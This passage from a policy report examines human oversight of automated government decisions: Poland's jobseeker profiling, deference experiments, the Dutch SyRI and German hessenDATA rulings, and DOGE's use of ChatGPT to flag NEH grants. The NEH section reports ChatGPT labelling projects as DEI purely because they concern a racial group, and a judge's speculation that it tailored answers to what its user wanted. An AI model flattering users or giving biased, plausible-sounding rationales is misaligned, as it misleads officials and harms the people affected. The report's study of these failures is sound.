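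These duties will arrive later than planned. On 13 May 2026, the Council confirmed a deal to amend the Act (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, 2026). High-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is unlikely to help many claimants before those dates.

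The Act's definition of AI is also not meant to cover software that only executes rules written entirely by people. A points system that civil servants devised, like the one Poland ran for five years, could therefore fall outside Articles 14 and 86, even if it decides which claimants get help.

### Three profiles for the unemployed

Before 2014, Polish employment officers chose help for each jobseeker individually, and most jobseekers had access to almost everything on offer. The government thought this was inefficient and left too much to the judgment of local staff. An amendment that took effect on 27 May 2014 required every office to sort jobseekers into three "profiles of assistance", each with its own package of support.

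Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) described the tool in its judgment K 53/16, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (2018). The tool had 24 questions. The computer answered eight from the registration record, such as age, sex, education and time out of work, and an employment officer called a client counsellor entered the remaining answers during an interview. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points on one or both of two scales, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to return to it. Long unemployment, poor education and registering in order to claim social assistance all scored high. The more points people had, the lower the system rated their chances of finding work.

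| Profile | Rated chances | What it opened | Share of the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Best | Job placement and, in justified cases, training, vouchers, or a grant or loan to start a business | 2–5% |
| II | Middling | Almost all services and subsidies, apart from the integration programme for profile III | About two-thirds |
| III | Worst | Group counselling and workshops, outsourced job support, special programmes and supported jobs; careers advice in justified cases | About 30% |

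The shares come from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the end of the system, and roughly match the ministry's figures for the first two years. Profile III was meant to offer intensive help to those who needed it most. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that offices hardly ever launched the optional programmes and outsourced few services, so most people in profile III had no help available. One counsellor told the researchers that the profile was "a big plus" because she did not have to take care of the people in it.

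The national audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The system scored women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III, the category for people with the greatest difficulties. A factor such as disability can lengthen someone's job search without any prejudice from the designers. It became a reason to refuse help only because profile III offered the least help.

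### A power that staff rarely used

Counsellors could replace the computer's profile with another if they entered a detailed written justification. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite 2015 ministry figures showing that counsellors did this in 0.58% of all profilings, although 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once. AlgorithmWatch similarly reports just under one in 100. Both figures describe the early period, and the Tribunal found in 2018 that nobody had complete, current information on how often counsellors departed from the result or how they did so.

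Lack of time was one obstacle to changing the computer's profile. In 2014 each counsellor had 234 unemployed people on average. According to ministry statistics, the average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the computer had not already answered. In 2015 most interviews took no more than four minutes. Counsellors could accept the profile without doing anything further, but to change it they had to write a justification while the next client waited.

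Staff also knew the ministry could see what they had done. When a counsellor tried to change a profile, the software displayed a warning that the system records all such changes. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision. Nobody would ask a counsellor to explain a profile she had left alone, even if it was wrong.

The ministry's handbook discussed counsellors' doubts about the automatic profile in cases where the person had seemed to answer insincerely, but it did not present the override as a remedy for jobseekers. It also advised staff to hide the list of possible answers, for fear that people would learn which ones led to better help. Staff who followed this guidance would use the override mainly to catch people who gamed the questionnaire, and less to help those who had been wrongly profiled.

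The official rate still understates counsellors' influence, because they could shape the outcome through the answers they chose. When somebody named homelessness as the obstacle to finding work, none of the 22 available answers fitted. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she would choose "too much competition" if employers were put off by the missing address, or a lack of "self-presentation" skills if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the score. Adjusting an answer left no trace, as in Australian aged care, and in Poland it also spared the counsellor the written justification.

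Practice also differed greatly between offices. Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights foundation, collected data from 35 of them. In some, counsellors changed profiles fairly often and on their own initiative, while in others they almost never did, or did so only when the jobseeker asked in writing. Even offices with similar numbers of clients differed. The share of counsellors who had ever changed a profile also suggests uneven use. If each had profiled just 234 people and changes had occurred at random, about three-quarters would have made at least one change, but only 49% had.

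### No separate appeal

A jobseeker could not appeal against her profile. If she refused to be profiled, the office had to remove her from the register of the unemployed, and she lost any unemployment benefit and her health insurance. The minister argued that people could ask for a new profile at any time. The Tribunal could find no clear legal basis for such a request, because the relevant provision addressed the offices and did not specify whether a jobseeker could start the process.

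Poland's human rights commissioner asked the Tribunal to declare the lack of an appeal unconstitutional, but it unanimously declined. It reasoned that a profile was a step towards later decisions, not a final ruling on anybody's rights, and that people could challenge the profile when they appealed against those decisions. It added that the constitution guarantees no right to a particular form of help from an employment office, and that Parliament could prioritise speed and cost over an appeal at every stage.

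The Tribunal cited two cases from an administrative court in Poznań. In one, an office had refused a woman a study grant because four months earlier it had put her in profile III, which excluded such grants. The court annulled the refusal, held that profiling must not be a mechanical application of a computer system, and told the authorities to profile her again after fully assessing her needs. In the other, a man complained that a counsellor had fitted his answers to the available options. He lost, partly because a recording of the interview showed him refusing to answer questions.

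AlgorithmWatch's statement that the unemployed could not challenge the computer's decision is therefore slightly too strong. The woman in Poznań got a remedy because she had applied for something specific and received a formal refusal. The Tribunal's answer works best for people who know to apply even after being told they are ineligible. Somebody whose counsellor tells her that profile III does not include training will probably not apply for it, and then she has no decision to appeal.

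### Criteria that Parliament never wrote

The Tribunal did find the system unconstitutional on another ground. Under the Polish constitution, only a statute can oblige people to disclose information about themselves, and a statute must set the principles and procedure for collecting it. The employment statute established the three profiles and what each offered. It let the labour minister decide how to assign people to the profiles, with no guidance except to improve their chances on the labour market.

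The minister's regulation listed general factors, such as age, skills and willingness to cooperate. The questions and points existed only in the software and an internal handbook. The ministry refused to publish them until Panoptykon won a court case in 2016. A jobseeker who read the statute and the regulation could not work out why she was in profile III. Members of Parliament may have known little more, because the draft regulation attached to the bill was already out of date when they debated it.

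The minister defended the arrangement by pointing out that employment offices had collected most of this data for years. The Tribunal did not accept long practice as a substitute for a statute. Its reasoning would also apply to a rent program that uses only existing tax records but combines them into a score that no law describes.

On the same day, the Tribunal sent Parliament and the minister a separate notice about further gaps (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r*, 2018). Neither the statute nor the regulation specified whether a counsellor could correct the computer. Counsellors had that power only through the software and the handbook, so the ministry could have removed it with an update. The Tribunal thought the law had to settle the point. It also thought people needed additional safeguards if profiling was fully automated, and referred to the GDPR's right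 to human intervention.

The government replied that no machine had been deciding. In the memorandum for the bill that followed, published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, it stated that the counsellor takes the final decision on the profile. The SCHUFA ruling, five years later, would have made that claim harder to defend, since staff followed the computer in more than 99% of cases. But counsellors interpreted and entered most of the answers themselves, so a court might have found that the processing was not solely automated. A jobseeker's claim under Article 22 would have been weaker the more the Polish counsellor steered the questionnaire.

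The Tribunal gave the legislature 12 months from publication, until June 2019, before the provision would lapse, according to the English text of the ruling, Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed K 53/16* (2018). The government chose to abolish profiling instead of writing the criteria into a statute. Flaszyńska (2020) attributes the decision mainly to the judgment and to an evaluation in the employment offices. The ruling ended the system for everybody, whereas changing 0.58% of profiles had helped, at most, the people whose profiles were changed. But it did not correct past profiles, and it came four years after the first ones.

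### What experiments show about deference

In 2021, Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight those policies expect. Most of the evidence then available concerned risk scores and similar tools. Later experiments had more varied results, and they help explain which parts of the Polish arrangement mattered.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with hypothetical decisions about teachers. The experiments tested for automation bias by giving some participants advice from an algorithm and others the same advice from a human expert. They also tested for "selective adherence", which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The first experiment, with 605 people, did not find that participants deferred more to the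 algorithm than to the expert, and neither did the other two. In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow negative advice when the teacher was from an ethnic minority, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible but untested. The findings suggest that Polish counsellors were not necessarily deferring to the computer because it was a computer. They might have changed a human expert's profiles just as rarely, particularly when a profile confirmed what they already thought of the long-term unemployed.

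*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, examined whether overseers correct a biased system. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending choices with AI advice. They followed advice from a discriminatory system as readily as advice from a fair one, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Each participant saw only individual cases, and so may have had little chance to notice a pattern that would be obvious across thousands.

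Language models give fluent reasons for their recommendations, which may make mistakes harder to spot. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged 73.3% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for doctors given unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

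All of these doctors had completed training in the use of AI, the kind the AI Act expects of overseers. The trial was small, and an agency would not knowingly buy a tool that is wrong in half of all cases. Rarer errors might do less damage in total but be harder to catch, because a reviewer who has seen 200 correct recommendations has little reason to check the next one closely. Benefits officials also differ from doctors in their training and in the time they have for each case, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

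Reviewers also disagree with the machine less often when disagreeing takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI-generated suggestions in an annotation task. Some only had to flag an error, while others also had to correct it. The second group was less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. Poland's requirement for a written justification imposed a similar burden, with the added risk of being questioned by a supervisor. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, so an agency that picks enthusiasts to oversee its new system may get worse oversight.

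Agencies can reduce the work of disagreeing with the software and still keep a record of the reasons. A counsellor could choose a reason from a short list in ten seconds, and the software could occasionally ask for one when she accepts a profile too, so that disagreeing is no longer the only choice that creates work. People will probably tick any box to get to the next file, so an office would still have to read a sample of cases in full.

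### Telling accuracy from deference

An override rate of 0.58% means counsellors changed 58 of every 10,000 profiles. The rate alone does not show how well they caught the tool's mistakes. If the tool got 60 of those profiles wrong and counsellors corrected 58, both the tool and the review would have worked very well. If it got 1,000 wrong and counsellors corrected only 58, the other 942 people would have gone without the right help, and the published rate would be the same.

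If *e* is the share of results that are wrong, *d* the share of those that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of right results that they wrongly change, then the override rate is *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*. Agencies tend to report only this rate, and readers cannot work out *e*, *d* or *f* from it. All 58 changes could even have made a correct profile worse.

The Polish evidence suggests that staff rarely changed profiles at least partly because they deferred to the tool. Offices with similar caseloads used the same tool but changed profiles at very different rates, which the tool's accuracy alone does not readily explain. Nearly 45% of respondents to the ministry's survey of employment offices said profiling did not help them direct support better, yet staff let almost every result stand. Interviews also lasted only about five minutes, which left staff little time to form their own opinion.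 This evidence does not show how many profiles were wrong.

A blind reassessment of a random sample, which Australia's aged-care review could use, would provide an estimate of the tool's error rate. With a sample of 500, the accurate tool in the example would produce about three disagreements and the poor one about 50. Two assessors should handle each case independently, because even careful assessors will sometimes disagree with each other, and the agency should not attribute those differences to the tool.

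That test estimates how often the tool is wrong but not how well reviewers notice its errors. To measure that, the agency can mix test files with known errors into the normal workload and count how many the reviewers correct, much as Qazi and colleagues planted errors in ChatGPT's advice. The files must belong to invented claimants so that no one loses a payment. A method that takes less work is to ask reviewers in a small share of real cases to record their own view before the software displays its result. If a reviewer chooses profile II and then switches to III after the software shows III, the agency can see the software's influence directly.

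Later outcomes alone may not show whether the tool was right. If the people in profile III remained unemployed, the tool might have predicted correctly, or they might have stayed out of work because the profile denied them training. The ministry could have tested this by offering profile II services to a random selection of people just above the cut-off for profile III and comparing how many of them found work with how many of the others did. Overrides can provide similar information only if counsellors use them often enough and don't choose people because they are the most likely to succeed.

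## Courts that set aside open-ended uses in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States

When a Polish counsellor changed a jobseeker's profile, the tool kept sorting everyone else until a constitutional ruling ended it. Courts in The Hague, Karlsruhe and New York have also overturned a system's legal basis or all of its output at once. In each case, officials had been largely free to choose what the software looked for, because the statute did not specify this or because no statute gave them any power at all. None of the judges had to decide whether the software was right about a particular person.

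### A Dutch fraud search with a secret model

The Dutch government used SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, to detect fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. The law behind it took effect in 2014. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality, the tax authority and a benefits agency, could agree on a joint search, often of a single neighbourhood, and ask the social affairs minister to run it. They could contribute data from 17 broad categories, including work, housing, debts, education and health insurance. A separate organisation replaced the names with codes, linked the files and applied a risk model. It then restored the names of people who matched the model, and government analysts examined those matches.

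If the analysts confirmed the risk, the person's data and score went to the responsible agency. Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020) lists a check of the paperwork, a house visit and a hearing to prepare sanctions as possible next steps. Nobody had to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so someone visited by an inspector could not know whether the visit followed a neighbour's tip or a data match.

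SyRI did not stop payments itself, so laws that restrict only the final decision, like those in Germany and Finland, would hardly have affected it. The Hague court relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It held that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even without direct legal consequences, so it did not need to decide whether SyRI made automated decisions as the GDPR defines them.

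Under Article 8, the state may interfere with private life if the law provides for it and strikes a fair balance between its aim and the intrusion. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight welfare fraud, but held that the legislation breached Article 8 because its safeguards were too weak. Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak (2020), in *SyRI-wetgeving in strijd met artikel 8 EVRM*, name three data protection principles that it did not satisfy: transparency, purpose limitation (using data only for a defined purpose) and data minimisation (using no more data than that purpose requires). The legislation allowed projects to use 17 categories of data, so it was hard to think of personal data that a project could not include.

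The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt. It told the court that the model was a simple decision tree, but the judges could not check this, so they assessed the system by what the legislation allowed, which did not rule out more advanced methods. The secrecy weakened the government's case because it could not prove that the model was as simple as it claimed. For the same reason, the court could not determine whether the model was biased. According to a press account of the ruling relayed by Leiden University, the use of SyRI in poor neighbourhoods might amount to discrimination based on income or migrant background.

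The court delivered its judgment on 5 February 2020, about six years after the legislation took effect. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*, a case summary by a human rights network, reports that the ruling voided the legislation and ended the government's use of SyRI. Strictly speaking, Dutch courts cannot strike down a statute, but they must disregard one that conflicts with a binding treaty, which had the same practical effect here. The judges did not order the government to disclose the models from earlier projects or destroy the data it had already collected. Someone who had lost a benefit after a SyRI house visit would have needed to bring her own case to get it back, and she still could not have seen the model. On 23 April 2020 the government announced that it did not plan to appeal.

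### Whether the next Dutch law restored SyRI

That same month the government sent parliament a bill on data sharing between agencies, the *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, which opponents called "Super SyRI". The bill gave a legal basis to four kinds of partnership, which deal with threats to the financial system, unexplained wealth, organised crime, and people whose problems involve both care and public safety. Members can pool their data and analyse it automatically. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority advised the Senate to reject the bill. The Senate approved it in June 2024, after further changes, and it took effect in March 2025.

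The Act did not bring back SyRI in its old form, because none of the four partnerships exists to search a neighbourhood for welfare fraud. It also addresses some of the court's criticism by naming the partnerships, requiring a person to check the result of an automated analysis before the partnership passes it on, and providing for advice on whether the processing is lawful. These are improvements on the SyRI law, which let changing groups of agencies propose a project and keep the model secret.

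However, the Act again lets agencies combine records that people gave to each of them for separate reasons, and look for patterns that no single agency would have seen. The limits on purpose are also fairly loose, because "organised crime" can cover a wide range of conduct, and the same household may interest both a crime partnership and a benefits office. Someone could use the three principles from 2020 to challenge a partnership, but she would first have to find out that it had analysed her data, which SyRI's targets could seldom do.

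### How German law ties police analysis to the threat

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave legislators much more detailed instructions in its judgment of 16 February 2023 on the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg. Hesse's police had been using hessenDATA, a platform based on software from the American company Palantir, since 2017, and they used it thousands of times a year. It connects police databases that officers previously had to search one by one, and shows links between people, addresses, vehicles and phone numbers. Hesse's parliament gave the platform a specific legal basis in 2018. Hamburg had a very similar provision but was not using such a platform.

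Both laws allowed the police to analyse stored data automatically in "justified individual cases" to prevent serious crimes. A group that included journalists, lawyers and activists complained to the court directly about the laws. They did not have to prove that the police had searched for them, something they would have had little chance of discovering.

The court applied the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide in principle who may use her data and for what. Automated analysis can interfere with that right both by using data for a purpose other than the one the police collected it for and by producing knowledge about people that the separate files did not contain. For example, a man who witnessed a burglary might leave his phone number with the police. If the platform finds that number in a suspect's call records three years later, an investigator might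 start looking into the witness.

The seriousness of the second interference depends on the type and amount of data and the method of analysis. Searching two databases for one licence plate intrudes very little, while using a learned model to assess how dangerous a person is from every file that names him intrudes a great deal. The court noted that self-learning systems carry a particular risk because people may no longer be able to trace how they reached a result. The greater the intrusion a law permits, the stronger the reason for the analysis must be.

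| What the law lets the police do | What the law must require first |
|---|---|
| Severe intrusion, such as an open-ended search for patterns in large amounts of data about people who are not suspects | A sufficiently specific danger to especially important interests, such as life, physical safety or liberty |
| Less severe intrusion, because the law restricts the data and the methods | A lower threshold, such as a specific danger to interests that are important but not among the most important |
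| Minor intrusion, because the restrictions are tight | Possibly no special danger, provided the police respect the limits on using data for new purposes |

For a danger to be "sufficiently specific", facts must point to a foreseeable kind of event and to particular people who may be involved, but the danger does not have to be imminent. Knowing from general experience that burglaries rise in winter would not be enough.

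Legislators can therefore choose between allowing powerful analysis in rare emergencies and allowing restricted analysis for routine work. Hesse and Hamburg had set almost no limits on data or methods and allowed police to analyze data well before any specific danger existed, so both provisions were unconstitutional. The court assessed what the statute permitted, so it made no difference that Hesse's police were not using the most intrusive methods. The Australian government relies on a similar assurance when it says it will automate only a small part of the planning power its disability law covers.

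The judges declared Hamburg's provision void. They let Hesse's stay in force until the end of September 2023 at the latest, but with much stricter conditions that they wrote themselves. The police could therefore keep using hessenDATA to prevent the most serious crimes while parliament drafted a new law. The ruling came about five and a half years after the platform was introduced.

### What German legislators did with the instructions

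In the summer of 2023, Hesse passed a new provision that ties the data the police may analyse to the seriousness of the threat. Other states then used the judgment as a guide when drafting their own laws. Bavaria gave its police a legal basis for their own Palantir platform in August 2024. In Baden-Württemberg, the police signed a contract with Palantir in March 2025, but the state parliament did not pass the law they needed to use the software until November. By then the state had committed to paying for the software, so rejecting the law would have been expensive.

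The ruling limited the technology but also helped it spread, because a minister who had hesitated to buy a legally doubtful analysis platform could now ask lawyers to draft a provision that followed the court's criteria. This outcome is reasonable if the new laws keep to those criteria, and the disputes since then have been about whether they do. In July 2025 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a litigation group that had also supported the earlier complaints, challenged Bavaria's law before the Constitutional Court. It argues that the law still exposes too many uninvolved people to analysis and sets the thresholds too low. The coalition agreement of the federal government that took office in 2025 promises the federal security authorities automated data analysis, which would have to meet the same criteria.

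These criteria are harder to remove than the conditions in section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act. An ordinary majority in Bavaria's parliament could drop the ban on automating discretionary decisions, but it cannot allow the police unlimited data analysis, because the limit on such analysis comes from the constitution. However, each new version of a police law may need another complaint and several more years before anybody knows whether it is valid.

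### How ChatGPT came to classify American research grants

Of the three cases, only the American one involves a language model. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, archives and public education. The most detailed account is the federal court's decision in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, titled *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026).

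In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI as low, medium, high or not applicable. In March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body within the Executive Office of the President, took over the review. Neither had worked in government before or had any experience of awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay".

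Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications. Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets from which DOGE drew up the final list.

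ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, with an explanation that only repeated the project's subject and added "#DEI". It also answered yes for a series of discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans. It answered no for a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would discuss war literature, explaining that the programme "focuses on veterans".

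Judge McMahon describes DOGE as using a mixture of staff ratings, keyword searches and ChatGPT answers to choose which grants to end. She also certified a separate subclass of recipients whose grants DOGE had cancelled without marking them as DEI, in her view because the Biden administration had awarded them. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) therefore overstates ChatGPT's part when it says that DOGE adopted the chatbot's outputs wholesale as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants.

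### An agency head who could not override

The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, tried to save some of the grants. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling grants whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added that it was "your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had produced the rationales. When lawyers later showed him examples, he agreed that several made no sense.

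The termination notices carried McDonald's name, but DOGE had drafted them and sent them from addresses outside the agency. About 40 Biden-era grants survived. Legally, McDonald had much stronger powers than a Polish counsellor, since Congress had put the agency's head in charge of its grants. He still could not use those powers, because the people who controlled the list did not intend to let him change it.

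### The test of authority

McMahon first asked whether DOGE had any legal power to end the grants. Under the NEH's statute, the chairperson awards grants after hearing from a council of private citizens with expertise in the humanities. The statute also sets out what may happen if a recipient fails to fulfil the purpose of a grant. It gives DOGE no role. The government pointed to the president's executive orders, but an executive order cannot create a power that Congress has not granted. The orders also directed agency heads to act "in consultation with" DOGE staff, which left the decision with the agency.

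Under this kind of review, a court can find an act *ultra vires* (beyond the official's powers) only if no statute rules out review, the claimant has no adequate alternative procedure, and the official plainly exceeded the powers that Congress granted. American courts apply this test strictly to stop people from using it for ordinary disagreements about what a statute means. McMahon thought this an unusually clear case because DOGE had no delegated power that it could have misread.

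The court would have reached the same conclusion on this point if Fox had sorted the grants by hand. In Ana's case, the equivalent would be a team from the prime minister's office cancelling rent supplements across the country while the Director of Housing signed the letters. The quality of the team's software would not matter, because someone else held the mandate.

### Why the outputs were the government's own

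The software mattered more to the two constitutional claims. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for their viewpoints, even by withdrawing a grant it was never obliged to award. Equal protection forbids it to treat people differently by race unless it has a compelling reason and the measure is narrowly tailored, and also sets demanding tests for distinctions by religion and sex. McMahon found hundreds of rationales in which ChatGPT marked a project as DEI solely because it concerned people of a particular race, sex or other protected group. For example, ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black Americans in 1873, because the event had affected Black civil rights.

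The government replied that it had not classified anybody by race and, according to Ascher, tried to present the exchange with ChatGPT as mere "context" for the real decisions. McMahon held that once officials adopt a model's classifications as part of an official act, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. Fox had copied the answers word for word and had done nothing to prevent the model from discriminating. At his deposition he defended several of the answers, saying that the Colfax film counted as DEI because it focused on a single race.

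Her reasoning is convincing because, if an agency could blame the model, an official who wanted to discriminate would only have to phrase the question vaguely and avoid asking how the model reached its answer. The cancelled grant harms the filmmaker however ChatGPT reached its answer. The same reasoning should apply to a government AI agent that sends its own notices, since the agency would have chosen the agent, its instructions and its access to the mailing system. But a district court's ruling does not bind other judges, and this one leaves open the harder case of an official who reads a model's answer, does some research and then writes her own reasons.

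McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred what Fox wanted and produced rationales to match. Language models tend to agree with their users, but this was speculation about these answers. Her conclusion does not depend on it, because DOGE adopted the answers and was responsible for them however they came about.

### What the court had to uncover

The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision. None mentioned ChatGPT, keyword searches or DOGE's role. The court found the record plainly incomplete and ordered the government to supply the rest. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and the claimants' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath.

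This evidence changed McMahon's decision on whether DOGE had exceeded its powers. In a 2025 ruling, before any of it was available, she thought the claimants were unlikely to show this. A year later she decided the point in their favour without a trial. Other evidence had been lost because officials used a messaging app that deleted messages automatically. She declined to penalise the government for this because the claimants had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to obstruct the case.

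An individual appeal would probably not have uncovered any of this. The notice to grantees mentioned the agency's changed priorities and the president's agenda, but not ChatGPT or DEI. It claimed that "exceptional circumstances" made the usual notification process impossible. A historian who appealed on the basis of that notice would have argued about the merits of her book, without knowing that a chatbot had classified a two-sentence summary of it.

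### A complete victory without immediate payment

On 7 May 2026, 13 months after the notices, McMahon declared all the terminations unlawful and without legal effect. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. She also certified a class, so the ruling covers recipients who never joined the lawsuit, and the government must inform each of them in writing.

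Her order does not require the government to pay anyone immediately. Claims for money owed under a contract with the US federal government generally go to a separate court, the Court of Federal Claims. That court cannot set aside an unconstitutional decision, and it cannot hear a claim while another lawsuit on the same facts is pending elsewhere. Recipients may therefore have to win two lawsuits, one after the other. *A Federal Judge Ruled the NEH Grant Terminations Unconstitutional* (Cummings, 2026), a post on a company's blog, reported on 20 May that the money had not been paid out.

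For some recipients, even prompt payment would come late. Benjamin Holtzman, a historian in New York, had a grant that ran until August 2025 and barred him from teaching, so he had no other income when he lost it. An earlier injunction had stopped the government from spending the money on something else, but it could not restore his lost research year.

The government had 60 days from the entry of judgment to appeal. Ascher's article mentions no appeal, but it was published on 2 July, just before that period could have ended.

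### Whether judges can review a model's reasoning

In the NEH case, McMahon did not rule on whether asking a chatbot for a 120-character answer counts as reasoned decision-making. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American courts must set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", roughly meaning that the agency did not reason properly from relevant facts. The claimants also challenged the decisions on this ground, but she did not decide it because recent interim orders of the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether district courts may hear such claims about grants.

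The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, an essay by the legal research intern Arvind Salem, argues that courts are poorly equipped to review agency decisions made with language models. An agency must not rely on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, but with a language model, neither the agency nor the judge can be sure which factors influenced the result, and the model's explanation may be inaccurate. Agencies also buy many of these systems from companies that keep the training data confidential. Much of that data comes from social media and forums, so a model may have learned prejudices that would be plainly illegal grounds for an official decision.

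Judges cannot directly observe an official's thinking either, so they review the procedure, checking whether the agency gathered evidence, heard objections and gave reasons that fit the record. Salem doubts that this substitute will work for AI. Courts accept it for people because there is no alternative to human officials, whereas an agency can choose not to use a model. Models also have no equivalent of an official's oath or legal protection for reporting wrongdoing.

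The NEH case suggests he is partly wrong. McMahon did not need to know how ChatGPT worked, because the prompt and the answers were in a spreadsheet. Ascher points out that such direct evidence of a discriminatory motive is extremely rare in constitutional cases. Prejudiced officials seldom write down a reason for each of hundreds of rejections. The human safeguards Salem describes did not prevent the cancellations either, although the NEH's acting chairman objected to some of them.

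But DOGE made the case unusually easy because it asked openly about DEI and the answers included the forbidden criterion. Suppose an agency asks a model to score 1,400 applications for "public value" from 1 to 10, and the model gives slightly lower scores to projects on Black history. To explain those scores, the model would probably cite a narrow audience or an unclear method, and each explanation would sound plausible. Salem's objection is strong here, since a judge who read the explanations one at a time would find nothing wrong.

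A court could still find the fault by testing the model's behaviour. An expert could take 200 of the applications, change only the group each project studies, and run them through the model again. If "Black veterans" consistently scored half a point lower than "Texas veterans", the judge would have good evidence of an improper factor without examining the model's internal workings. The agency would need to have kept the exact model version, the prompt and the inputs, and a company that replaces its model every few months may no longer offer the old one. A duty to preserve all three, in a record similar to the dossiers that Caputo proposes, would help judges more than an explanation written by the model.

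Ascher argues for addressing the problem earlier in the process, by using language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the results. By that standard, the NEH could have used a model to help find grants for a specialist to read, but not to replace the specialist's reading. The rule is sound, but the experiments on deference show that a check easily becomes a formality once the model is usually right.

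### What rulings reach and what appeals reach

A court ruling can help people who do not know they have been affected. Few residents could have appealed against a SyRI flag, because nobody told them about it, and a witness whose number appears in hessenDATA is not notified. Organisations and a few individuals brought those cases on everyone's behalf. Judges can also set conditions for the next law and compel the government to produce documents. The tribunal members who set aside individual Robodebt debts had neither power.

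These cases need claimants with money, lawyers and patience. Three national scholarly associations and the Authors Guild backed the NEH lawsuits, and a union and several civil society groups backed the one about SyRI. Recipients of a small local benefit may have no such allies. Even with such backing, the Dutch and German cases took years, during which the systems kept running. The NEH case was quicker, but DOGE had made all its decisions within a few weeks, so the only thing left to prevent was a repetition.

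A ruling on legality also does not help someone whom a lawful system has treated badly. Even if Hesse's new police law is constitutional, it may still lead investigators to the wrong man because two people share a name. If the Australian department had followed the law, a judge could not raise an older person's level of care. A merits reviewer with the power to replace the result could raise it that month, without finding that anybody had broken the law.

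The two kinds of override work best when one leads to the other. Repeated successful appeals can give lawyers evidence for a case against the whole system, provided someone publishes or counts them. A ruling against a system should, in turn, prompt the agency to reopen its earlier decisions. The Hague court did not order this. McMahon came closer by requiring the government to write to every grantee, so a scholar who had given up on her project at least learns that the cancellation was void and that she may be able to claim the money in another court.

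## Appeals against AI-assisted refusals in US Medicare

When an automated system is lawful but sometimes wrong, people usually have to contest its mistaken refusals one at a time. Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for Americans aged 65 and over and some disabled people, began a large test of such a system on 1 January 2026. Private companies now use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments, and they earn money when a refusal stands.

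### Permission before treatment

In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers receive public money to cover the people who choose them. Advantage plans routinely require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get approval before giving a treatment. Traditional Medicare rarely required it, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), a brief by the health policy research organisation KFF.

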